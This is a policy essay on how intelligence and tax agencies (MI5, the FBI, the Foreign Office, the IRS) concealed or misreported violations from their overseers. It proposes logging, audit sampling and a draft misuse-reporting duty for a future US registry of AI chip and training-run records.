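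The tribunal also blamed the Home Office, which had known of the "red" risk since December 2016. Its officials took "risk" to mean that MI5 might break the law one day, and did not ask which obligations it might breach or whether it was already in breach. They held one meeting about it, in February 2017, and took no minutes. The judges quoted a Canadian ruling that described the same habit at an intelligence service, which had labeled plainly illegal activity a "high legal risk" and then weighed it against the benefits. They found the Home Secretary's failure to inquire further irrational.

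Despite these findings, the tribunal refused to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data, because either step would be very damaging to national security. MI5 had been entitled to collect the material and had kept only a small proportion of it too long, and there was no evidence of harm to any individual. The tribunal awarded no compensation. It treated IPCO's intervention and its own published findings as the remedy, and reported to the Prime Minister.

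The campaign groups had also argued that the whole system of oversight was inadequate because it relied on MI5 to report its own failures. The tribunal rejected this, pointing to IPCO's vigorous response after February 2019. That response is good evidence that IPCO can deal with a problem it knows about, but it does little to answer the groups' complaint that the Commissioner had not known for almost three years.

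### How the FBI misled its own lawyers

In the United States, the Justice Department's inspector general exposed most of what the FBI had concealed about Carter Page, the former Trump campaign adviser. The FISC approved surveillance of Page in October 2016 and renewed it three times, last in June 2017. FBI staff supplied the facts, NSD's lawyers presented them to the court and an FBI agent swore to them. The government itself reported only some of the misstatements and omissions, in July 2018.

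In December 2019, eight days after that report, Judge Rosemary Collyer responded with an order, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2019). Collyer wrote that FBI staff who mislead NSD "equally mislead the FISC", and gave examples:

- An agent gave NSD an account of Page's relationship with another US agency that contradicted a memorandum from that agency.
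- Staff exaggerated how much support they had for reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer.
- All four applications included a report that Page had met two powerful Russians, but not that Page had told an FBI source he had never met them.
- An FBI lawyer apparently tried to mislead the agent who swore to the fourth application about whether Page had been another agency's source.

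NSD could not correct errors without the relevant facts, but it also missed information that it had. Before the first application, the FBI gave an NSD lawyer a document containing comments by Steele that cast doubt on one of his own sources. None of the four applications mentioned those comments.

Collyer thought the errors were frequent enough to cast doubt on other FBI applications. She gave the government until 10 January 2020 to explain under oath how it would make them accurate and complete. The court then appointed David Kris, a former head of NSD, to assess the plan, and Kris found it insufficient. Under the new procedures, agents had to complete a fuller questionnaire about facts that might weaken their case, and an informant's handler had to confirm the application's statements about the informant. In March 2020 Judge James Boasberg required FBI staff to attest that each application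 fairly reflected any information that might cast doubt on it. He also barred staff from helping with new applications if they were under disciplinary or criminal review over their work on earlier ones.

NSD lawyers had traditionally compared a sample of applications with files in which agents kept a supporting document for each factual statement. This can catch unsupported claims but usually misses omissions, because an agent who leaves a fact out of the application has no reason to put it in the file. NSD therefore added completeness reviews, which look for important information that the FBI held but left out of an application.

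Even the older check had worked badly. The inspector general sampled 29 other applications and reported in March 2020 that the FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements, although the Justice Department later judged only a handful of these to be material.

### The documents the Foreign Office withheld

IPCO can compel an agency to hand over documents, but first it has to know they exist. In November 2023 its inspectors reviewed authorizations at the Foreign Office for acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful. They noticed that some applications referred to assessments they had not seen. According to IPCO, the department refused to produce them, and on 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, the Foreign Secretary upheld the refusal. The department argued that the documents fell outside the Commissioner's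 remit and that a summary of the Foreign Secretary's conclusions was enough.

No public authority had refused the Commissioner a document before. Sir Brian Leveson, who had succeeded Fulford, sent the new government's Foreign Secretary a legal analysis and a formal demand, and the department released the documents in September 2024. IPCO did not report finding any violation in them. Leveson was more concerned about the precedent, because a department that decides what is relevant can keep inspectors from seeing a violation. The inspectors were also partly lucky, because they would not have known what to ask for if the applications had not mentioned the assessments.

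### Agent X

In March 2024 IPCO removed a correct finding from an inspection report because MI5 had insisted it was false. The report concerned "X", an MI5 informant whom the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone had investigated over allegations of extremism and the abuse of two women. MI5's normal policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is an informant, but in June 2020 its head of communications told De Simone that X was one, to persuade him to leave X out of a broadcast.

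The High Court's *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (2025) describes what happened when the government later asked the court to stop the BBC from identifying X. In January 2022 a senior MI5 officer, "Witness A", stated that MI5 had kept to its policy in those conversations. The BBC could not attend the secret parts of the case, so security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represented it there. They asked whether MI5 had made notes of the conversations and how Witness A could be sure.

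The government replied that nobody had made notes and that MI5 had no policy of recording every call with a journalist. The judges later concluded that both statements were apparently false. The government also treated the lack of a record as evidence for its account, on the grounds that MI5 would have recorded any departure from its policy. De Simone could have contradicted this, but the rules kept the exchange secret from him.

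IPCO's inspectors examined X's file in August 2022 and concluded that MI5 had told the BBC about him. MI5 denied it. In December 2023 Leveson defended the finding and asked for any documents from the time that supported the denial. MI5 had none, but gave him the evidence it had prepared for the High Court. IPCO withdrew the finding, partly because of that evidence and partly because De Simone's statement had not claimed that MI5 confirmed X's role.

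The withdrawal then affected another case. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Beth v Security Service* (2025) concerns a claim against MI5 by one of X's former partners. The tribunal's own counsel saw the secret correspondence between IPCO and MI5, but felt unable to question IPCO's revised conclusion and did not pursue the point. In June 2024 the tribunal ruled that MI5 could still refuse to say whether X was an informant. By then the High Court, IPCO and the tribunal had all accepted MI5's account and appeared to confirm one another, but none had independent evidence for it.

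De Simone had independent evidence because he had recorded one of the calls. When he told MI5 in November 2024 that the BBC planned to report on the false evidence, government lawyers stood by Witness A's entire account. MI5's legal team listened to the recording on 13 December, and five days later the lawyers told the judge that part of the evidence might be wrong.

In July 2025 the High Court ruled that MI5 had misled two courts, the special advocates and the Commissioner. An external review for MI5 had blamed an officer's faulty memory, and an internal investigation had found no deliberate deception. The judges would not rely on either because both had serious procedural flaws, and they recommended an inquiry under the Commissioner. According to the BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence*, the judges had the impression that they had to extract the truth from MI5.

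On the same day, IPCO (2025) responded that its inspectors had been right. It added that the disclosure was "not a material issue" for its own purposes, because MI5 should have kept a clear record whether or not it had told the BBC, and the final report had criticized MI5 for not doing so. That is fair as far as IPCO's findings on record-keeping go, but the withdrawn finding was material to the tribunal's counsel, who dropped the issue because of it.

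The inquiry found that the officer who spoke to De Simone had known throughout what he had done and had not reported it, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). Others at MI5 also knew that he had departed from the policy. The inquiry also found that he had not obtained proper authorization, although the High Court had earlier described him as authorized. The Home Secretary promised to strengthen oversight of MI5, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). Reuters' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) reports that the High Court decided in November that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its staff would not be in the public interest. The court left open the possibility of police passing evidence of a crime to prosecutors.

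### Which checks exposed the failures

| Failure | What exposed it | What other checks did |
|---|---|---|
| MI5's unlawful data handling | MI5's own late report | Earlier inspections missed how serious it was; litigation later made internal papers public |
| The Page applications | The inspector general | NSD and the court had relied on the FBI's account four times |
| The Foreign Office's withheld documents | IPCO's inspectors | A formal legal demand secured their release |
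| MI5's false account about X | The BBC's recording | Inspectors found the truth but withdrew it; special advocates asked the right questions and got false answers |

Unlike a reporting duty, inspection can find violations an agency does not recognize. In 2023 IPCO found that MI5 had arrangements with companies for the voluntary disclosure of communications data. MI5 and GCHQ believed that the code of practice allowed this, so neither saw an error to report. Leveson disagreed and ruled that both had made a relevant error. The government has since deleted the paragraph at issue from the code. Similarly, NSD's lawyers came across the FBI's contact filter while reviewing a field office.

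But access is not enough if inspectors don't know which system to examine or drop a finding when the agency denies it. The tribunal in Beth's case called for unannounced inspections to test whether public bodies were telling the truth, according to the Centre for Women’s Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s judgment on MI5’s false evidence* (2025). Such inspections would make it harder for an agency to prepare its account, though inspectors would still have to find the right records.

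The inspector general had access to the FBI's files and staff and could investigate the Page case more deeply than a judge could. But such reviews are slow and rare, and few surveillance targets are well known enough to prompt one.

Court-appointed advisers exposed none of the four failures. The court appointed Kris after the inspector general's report, and the special advocates could question MI5 but not search its files.

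No whistleblower exposed any of them either, although Snowden's leaks prompted the 2013 inquiry that nearly uncovered MI5's data problem. British law lets officials give the Commissioner information without breaching their duty of confidence. MI5 staff wrote about the technology environment in board papers for years, but nothing in the tribunal's judgment suggests any of them went directly to the Commissioner.

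Litigation revealed more about what officials had known, and when, than about the violations themselves. The campaign groups sued after the government had announced the problem, and their case brought out the internal papers and the Home Office's part in the problem. Litigation also depends on the agency's candor. An earlier case about MI5's bulk data, begun in 2015, did not expose the agency's misuse of communications data because MI5 failed to disclose it.

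The BBC succeeded where the courts and IPCO had failed because De Simone had taken part in the conversations and kept his own evidence. Journalists covering secret surveillance are rarely in that position.

### Why incident counts can mislead

The number of incidents an agency reports depends on three things:

Reported incidents = violations × share that staff notice × share of those that staff report

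Suppose staff commit 1,000 violations in a year, notice 20% of them and report 90% of those they notice. The overseer receives 180 reports. If better audits raise the share noticed to 50% the next year while violations fall to 800, the overseer receives 360 reports, twice as many even though compliance has improved. If instead the only change is that staff become afraid and report just 45% of the violations they notice, the overseer receives 90 reports and could mistake the drop for better compliance.

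A low count of reported errors can be misleading. According to IPCO, MI5 reported 36 errors in 2017, the fewest in any year from 2017 to 2024. Throughout 2017 it was holding data unlawfully in the technology environment, but it reported no errors in the "systems" category for that year or the next. In 2019, after the problem came out, it reported 130 errors, 13 of them in systems.

An agency that searches thoroughly for its errors can also look worse than one that doesn't. After finding that it had kept access to one covert camera beyond the authorized period, MI5 reviewed its procedures and found ten more cases in which a camera had run too long or a cancellation had been late. If MI5 had corrected the first error and stopped there, it would have had one error to report instead of eleven.

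A fall in reported errors is just as ambiguous. Police forces, prisons, local councils and similar bodies reported 131 errors in covert surveillance, property interference, hacking and the use of informants in 2023, and 82 in 2024. Errors involving informants fell from 43 to 14, which accounts for more than half of the drop. Staff may have become more careful, or they may have recognized fewer of their mistakes.

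When an agency reports fewer incidents, it may have committed fewer violations or reported a smaller share of them. Inspectors can find out which by checking a random sample of records and counting how many of the violations they find the agency had already reported. If it had reported 40 out of 50, its reporting rate is about 80%. If the next year's sample again contains 50 violations but the agency had reported only 20 of them, a drop in its total reports almost certainly reflects a lower reporting rate rather than better conduct.

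IPCO cites the fact that authorities report most known errors themselves as a sign of a strong reporting culture. This is a weaker test, because authorities would also account for most known errors if inspectors found hardly any. Random sampling is better, but it covers only the systems that inspectors know about, and in 2017 they did not know what MI5 was keeping in the technology environment.

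## Detecting and disclosing misuse of compute records

Inspectors couldn't check MI5's technology environment properly because nobody, including MI5, fully knew what was in it. A government building a new registry of AI chips and training runs can avoid that problem by deciding what the system will log before any official uses it. The United States still has time to do this because most of the records officials have proposed to collect don't exist yet.

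### Which compute records governments hold

The US government's main compute records are currently probably its export-license files. A company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to a restricted destination must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The application lists the buyer, final user, quantity and purpose. By January 2026, BIS had also made customer identity checks a condition of some licenses, according to *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from VOVE ID, a vendor with an interest in such checks.

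The files would be much larger if the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had survived. It extended licensing to most of the world and capped the number of chips many countries could receive. The cap could rise if providers met security standards and agreed to strict reporting, or if the country's government reached an understanding with the United States, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce them, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. The department also withdrew a later draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported in March.

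Congress may soon add location data to compute records. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check that exported AI chips have not been smuggled to places such as China. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators are considering for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him they could do it.

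The method used to check a chip's location would determine how revealing the records are. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods and gives it up to a year to impose one. An inspection shows where a chip was on one day, while regular signals from the chip could create a history of where a company keeps its hardware and when the hardware moves. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The final text of the defense bill was due in December.

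In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for US companies that rent out computing power. They would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any they knew to be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, according to Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing Know Your Customer*. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and there is no sign that the department has finalized it since.

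A second proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have required companies to report quarterly, including on their plans for the next six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the thresholds as more than 10^26 operations for a training run, and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster with very fast network links. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to reach the training threshold.

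That rule rested mainly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on the Defense Production Act, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The executive order has since been repealed, and BIS appears never to have finalized the rule.

The European Union already receives some of this information. Its lawmakers rushed to add rules for generative models to the AI Act, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the proposed American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The Commission can also demand documents on the computing power and time used for training.

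Three US bills would create a Commerce Department regulator for the most advanced AI, which would bring more of these records into government. None had become law by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require audits and incident reports from developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

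In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already praised the idea of independent monitors working inside the companies. Such a monitor could read a company's training plans without searching a government database, so a registry's log would not record the access.

Published summaries of these rules and bills describe what companies must report, but none mentions requiring officials to report their own misuse of the records.

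### How officials could misuse them

| Misuse | Example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a rival or a critic | An official who hopes to join an AI company checks how many chips its main competitor has ordered | A search unconnected with any case assigned to that official |
| Leaking trade secrets | An official tells an investor when a company plans to start its next big training run | A download the official didn't need, or unusual trading in the company's shares |
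| Reusing data for an unrelated investigation | An immigration agency obtains the names and addresses of foreign cloud customers | A bulk transfer to an agency with no role in chip controls |
| Keeping data too long | A database still holds daily chip locations years after the government closed the license file | Records older than their deletion date |

Compute records contain few private messages, if any, but they can be worth a lot of money. Only a few companies train the largest models, and a competitor could learn from a single lookup how soon to expect the next model.

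Compute records could also help an official put pressure on a critic. Suppose a research group publishes an embarrassing study of the Commerce Department. An official looks up which cloud company the group uses, then mentions the group in a phone call to that company, which has an export license pending with the department. The company drops the group as a customer. Nobody has issued an order or disclosed a document, and the group may never learn why it lost its computing power.

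### How the IRS gave away 47,289 addresses

A recent case involving tax records shows how a whole agency can misuse a database. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax information, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing it with other agencies except under strict conditions (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). In April 2025 the IRS agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) with addresses for criminal investigations. That June ICE asked for the last known addresses of 1.28 million people, and on 7 August the IRS supplied 47,289.

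An agency that wants an address under this law must first give the IRS the address it already has, which stops other agencies from using the IRS as a national address book. It must also name the investigator responsible and explain why the information is relevant, according to Public Citizen, a campaign group that brought a similar lawsuit.

Shaw's *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Error Admission Sparks Congressional, Legal Backlash* explains that the check failed because the software was designed to confirm only that ICE had not left the address field blank, not that the field contained a usable address. An entry such as "Unknown Address" with a ZIP code could pass, as could any five- or nine-digit number, even if it was not a real ZIP code.

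Taxpayer groups were already suing over the agreement. In September 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ordered the IRS to tell the court within 24 hours about any new request from immigration authorities, according to Law360's *Center for Taxpayer Rights et al v. Internal Revenue Service et al* (2025). In November she blocked the policy and required the IRS to inform the court before disclosing more, TaxProf Blog's *ICE and the IRS* (2025) reported.

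The Treasury told the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, about the error in January 2026 and asked for its help disposing of the data, according to PBS's *Data of thousands of taxpayers wrongly shared with DHS, court filing says*. The *Washington Post* first reported the error publicly, citing three people familiar with the matter, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Judge Says IRS 'Violated the IRC Approximately 42,695 Times'*. The IRS confirmed the story in a court filing on 11 February, six months after the transfer.

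In that filing, the IRS said that less than 5% of the disclosures, or fewer than 2,400 addresses, were flawed. Two weeks later, Kollar-Kotelly found that the agency had broken the law about 42,695 times, according to Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026). That is 90% of the total. The IRS seems to have counted only the entries it recognized as incomplete, while the judge counted disclosures the agency made without first determining that ICE had supplied the taxpayer's address. When an agency reports its own violations, it decides, at least initially, which interpretation of the law to use in counting them.

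The government blamed an "inadvertent misapplication" of a lawful policy, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*. Another appeals ruling gave the government some support. It held that the IRS may disclose an address if the request is complete, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*. But the problem in this case was incomplete requests, and in September 2026 an appeals court upheld the order blocking the policy. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the IRS had automated the process "without any individual review".

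According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Improperly Shares Immigrants' Data with ICE*, the February filing did not specify whether the IRS would tell the people affected. After a contractor, Charles Littlejohn, leaked the records of more than 400,000 taxpayers, the agency had written to them, but only years later. Senators also asked whether ICE had questioned, arrested or deported anyone because of the disclosures.

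A small audit could have exposed this violation at the start. If 90% of the disclosures were unlawful, ten records chosen at random would almost certainly include an unlawful disclosure. But auditors who used the IRS's narrower reading, which gives a 5% failure rate, would have had only about a 40% chance of finding a violation among the ten.

### Confidentiality and breach rules that already apply

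US law protects business records mainly against disclosure. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts license applications from public records requests unless the government decides that release is in the national interest. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals confidential business information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The Defense Production Act contains a similar ban, which would have covered the proposed reports on training runs.

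These laws do little about an official who looks up a company and tells nobody. Congress made unauthorized browsing of tax files a crime in 1997, but has not passed an equivalent for compute records. Prosecutors can't rely on the main computer-crime statute either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a license-plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database for his work, so the search did not violate that statute, despite his corrupt motive.

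Two general duties could require a US agency to report some misuse. The head of a department must promptly tell the Attorney General about evidence that its staff have committed federal crimes. Agencies must also tell Congress about a major information-security incident within seven days of having good reason to think one has occurred. Under government guidance, a breach is major if it affects the personal information of at least 100,000 people or is likely to cause serious harm, for example to national security. Five improper searches by one official would normally fall far below that threshold.

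The Privacy Act adds little because it protects only citizens and permanent residents. It does not cover companies or most of the foreign customers whom cloud providers would have to identify.

The EU comes closer to requiring self-reporting. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, request only data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. Under data protection law, an EU institution must report a personal data breach to the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent body, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. This duty could apply if an official improperly looked up a named engineer, but probably not if the official looked up a company's chip order, because the order isn't personal data.

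### A hypothetical registry with 40,000 searches

Suppose a government registry of compute records logs 40,000 searches a year and auditors review 300 of them at random. If 360 of the searches (0.9%) are improper, the chance that all 300 reviewed searches are proper is about 0.991^300, or 7%. The auditors have about a 93% chance of finding at least one violation.

Suppose staff otherwise follow the rules, but one official makes five improper searches to help a friend's company. Each has a 300 in 40,000 chance of entering the sample, or 0.75%. The chance that the sample misses all five is 0.9925^5, or about 96%, so the auditors have about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. If the official makes five such searches every year for ten years, the chance that the auditors never see one is still about 69%.

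| Searches reviewed | Chance of finding at least one of 360 improper searches | Chance of finding at least one of five | Work, at five minutes a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 93% | 4% | 25 hours |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 23% | 167 hours |
| 5,200 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 433 hours |
| 14,800 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 1,233 hours |
| All 40,000 | 100% | 100% | 3,333 hours |

The table optimistically assumes that auditors recognize every improper search they see. An official who looks up a competitor of a friend's company may write "checking license compliance" as the reason. If auditors recognize only half of such reasons as false, the 4% falls to about 2%. A clean audit is also weak evidence of good conduct. Even if none of the 300 audited searches is improper, the full log could still contain almost 400 improper ones, at the usual 95% confidence level.

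A registry should keep using random samples to measure how common mistakes are. To catch one dishonest official, auditors need to examine every search or know which ones to examine. Software could alert them to searches for a company that has no open case, for an official's former employer, or for a group that has recently criticized the department. Suppose these alerts flag 800 searches a year and auditors examine all of them. If there are five improper searches and each has a 30% chance of triggering an alert, independently of the others, auditors have an 83% chance of catching at least one.

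In practice the searches wouldn't be independent, because one person's searches tend to look alike. If the official knows how to avoid the alerts, all five may go undetected, and at worst the chance of detection drops back to 30%. That is still about eight times the chance with the random sample. Auditors should keep the exact rules secret from users and change them from time to time.

Detecting and disclosing misuse both depend on a complete log. For years the FBI's system did not record choices in its contact filter as searches, and a compute registry could easily have the same flaw. Suppose an official has a good reason to list every large data center in Virginia. The log records one proper search. The official then filters the list down to one company, reads its chip orders, exports the other 60 entries to a spreadsheet and searches the spreadsheet at home. Unless the system records the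 filter and the export as searches, even a review of all 40,000 log entries would find nothing wrong.

The registry should log each filter, each record opened and each export, with the number of entries and the reason. It should log scheduled reports and automated queries in the same way. Officials should work inside the registry where possible, because it can't record what happens to a spreadsheet after it is exported.

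### A draft reporting duty

Better detection helps outsiders only if someone is required to tell them what the auditors found. The draft below adapts the surveillance rules to compute records. It would need an accompanying written list of permitted purposes, because without one there would be no set limit for an official to breach.

> **Clause 1 (Trigger).** An agency must report when anyone working for it has information suggesting that someone has searched, viewed, exported, shared or kept compute records in breach of a law, an agreement or a written procedure. The agency must do so even if its lawyers have not yet decided whether a breach occurred.

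The last sentence is a response to the FBI's filter, which the government discussed for months before deciding that using it counted as a search. It would also have covered the IRS's disclosures as soon as someone there noticed the bad addresses. Like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's Rule 13(b), the clause has no exception for small breaches. Typing errors that the user corrects before opening a record could go into a quarterly total instead, much as British authorities keep their own lists of near misses.

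The American surveillance rules come mostly from a single package that a court approves each year. Rules on compute records would come from several statutes, license terms and perhaps promises to foreign governments, which is why the clause mentions agreements.

> **Clause 2 (Deadlines).** The agency must send a first notice within five working days of the day anyone working for it first had that information. It must send a full report within 30 days, then an update every 90 days until it has fixed the problem.

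The NSA's deadline for reporting certain targets also runs from when the agency learns a fact. The 90-day updates come from the surveillance court's orders. If a colleague notices a suspicious search on Monday 7 December 2026, the first notice is due on Monday 14 December. The British deadline of ten working days from internal confirmation is easier to meet, but it lets the agency decide when the period starts.

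Courts can demand even faster reports, as in the order that gave the IRS 24 hours, though an agency can recognize an incoming request much more easily than misuse. Speed matters more for compute records than for much intercepted email, because a leaked plan for a training run is most valuable before the run begins. A company told within a week might still be able to change the plan.

> Clause 3, contents. The report must state when the misuse began, when anyone first suspected it, which system and records it involved, whom it affected, who received copies, and what the agency has done to stop it, recover the data and preserve the evidence. If the law is in dispute, the agency must count the violations under each plausible reading.

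The British interception code already calls for the date of first suspicion. The 2011 upstream case supports requiring a number for the scale of a violation, because the court learned the extent of that one only after it pressed the NSA for a sample. An agency that estimates the number should explain its method. The requirement to count under each reading comes from the IRS case, where it would have put both "under 5%" and "about 90%" before a judge in the first filing.

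A compute registry should be able to give exact figures more often than the NSA could. Its entries have fixed fields, such as company name and number of chips, whereas NSA staff had to read bundles of messages to learn what they contained. The registry will still struggle to trace information an official passed on by phone.

> **Clause 4 (recipients)** Reports go at the same time to the agency's inspector general and to an independent commissioner. The commissioner may inspect the registry without notice, demand any related document and suspend an official's or an agency's access. The commissioner must give Congress every report and publish yearly totals.

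This is modeled more on the British Commissioner than on the American court. The court's power comes largely from its yearly approval of surveillance, and compute records need no such approval. Inspectors who can open the registry themselves also depend less on the agency's account. The words "any related document" are included because of the Commissioner's dispute with the Foreign Office, which withheld documents it considered outside the Commissioner's remit.

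An inspector general could start work at once, without a new office. Members of Congress turned to the Treasury's inspector general when the IRS admitted its error. But the president can remove inspectors general, so they should not be the only ones to receive incident reports. A commissioner for a few thousand companies may seem excessive, but Congress could reduce the cost by giving the job to an existing independent body with staff who understand databases.

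> **Clause 5. Notice.** Within 30 days of the full report, the agency must notify each company or person whose records were misused, explaining what happened and how to seek a remedy. Only the commissioner may postpone notice, for up to 90 days at a time, and only to protect a specific investigation or a serious national security interest.

This clause differs most from surveillance practice. Britain requires notice only for errors that caused significant harm, and US law has no general duty to tell people about improper searches of intercepted messages. Tax law is a better precedent, because the government must notify a taxpayer when it charges someone with unlawfully inspecting the taxpayer's file or when an agency proposes to discipline an employee for doing so.

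A company that filed a report already knows that the government has its data, so telling the company about misuse usually reveals no secret. The agency also has the company's address, so it doesn't need to intrude further to send notice. Notice could still damage an investigation, for instance if the company is suspected of smuggling chips. Renewing each postponement of notice every 90 days addresses the Bingham Centre's complaint that nobody has to reconsider a British refusal to notify.

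Companies are also better able to act on a notice than most targets of surveillance. They have lawyers, and they can often estimate what a lost contract or a leaked plan cost them. But they need a clear right to sue, because the constitutional arguments that helped the surveillance court restrain the FBI are weaker for business records than for private messages. Taxpayers can already sue and claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure. A compute statute could offer the same, plus actual losses.

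Some companies won't take the department to court. A cloud provider that needs the department's approval for its next shipment may prefer not to, and a small customer may not be able to afford to. The commissioner should therefore be able to act without a complaint.

> **Clause 6 (Protection).** No agency or company may punish anyone for reporting suspected misuse to the agency, the inspector general, the commissioner or Congress. If an employee promptly reports their own honest mistake, the agency must treat that as a reason for leniency, but deliberate misuse gets no such protection.

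Federal law already protects most civil servants who report lawbreaking to an inspector general. It doesn't encourage people to report their own violations, and the FBI's experience suggests few will. Auditors, rather than the bureau's own field offices, found nearly all the known improper searches for Americans after the 2024 reforms. The clause also covers company staff, because a cloud provider's engineer may be the first to notice that a rival knows something that should be only in government files.

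Secrecy would usually be less of an obstacle to disclosing misuse than it was at MI5, where staff wrote about a serious problem for years and apparently never took it to the Commissioner. Much of a compute registry could be confidential without being classified, so an employee could more easily discuss a concern with a lawyer. The locations of foreign data centers may be an exception, because intelligence agencies would probably want to classify them.

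### Objections

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the hypothetical registry. At five minutes each, two full-time auditors could review all 40,000 searches in about a year. Harder cases would take longer, and the software for logs and alerts would add to the cost. But the total is small compared with the value of the information, since a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A registry with four million searches would need a different approach, probably full review of the most sensitive searches, alerts for the rest and a random sample to test whether the alerts work.

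Officials will object more strongly that disclosure could expose secret investigations. If the government tells a company about an improper search, the company may work out that other officials have been investigating it for good reasons. Clause 5 allows postponement in such cases, and the yearly totals need not name anyone. The search log is a greater danger because it would show which companies the government suspects of smuggling. A spy or a corrupt auditor could do more harm with it than with many of the records themselves. The registry should therefore record access to the search log too, and auditors should see only the part they are reviewing.

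In the IRS case, the government complained that the judge's order amounted to a "pre-clearance regime" that hampered its lawful work. The draft duty avoids that problem because it requires no outside approval before a search. However, the overseer learns of misuse only afterwards, when a leaked secret can't be recovered. Advance approval is probably worth the delay for bulk transfers to another agency. An outsider who read even a few of ICE's entries before August 2025 might have stopped the whole transfer.

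The worry that officials will stop making searches they should make is harder to dismiss. Some FBI employees fear this has happened under the bureau's stricter rules. Export officers who hesitate to look up a suspicious buyer could let a shipment of smuggled chips through. A compute registry could require less of its users than the FBI does, for example by letting them link a search to an open license file instead of writing a justification. Auditors could also check known smuggling cases for searches that officials should have made but didn't. If they found many, the rules would need loosening, and the government would have better evidence for that than the FBI has now.
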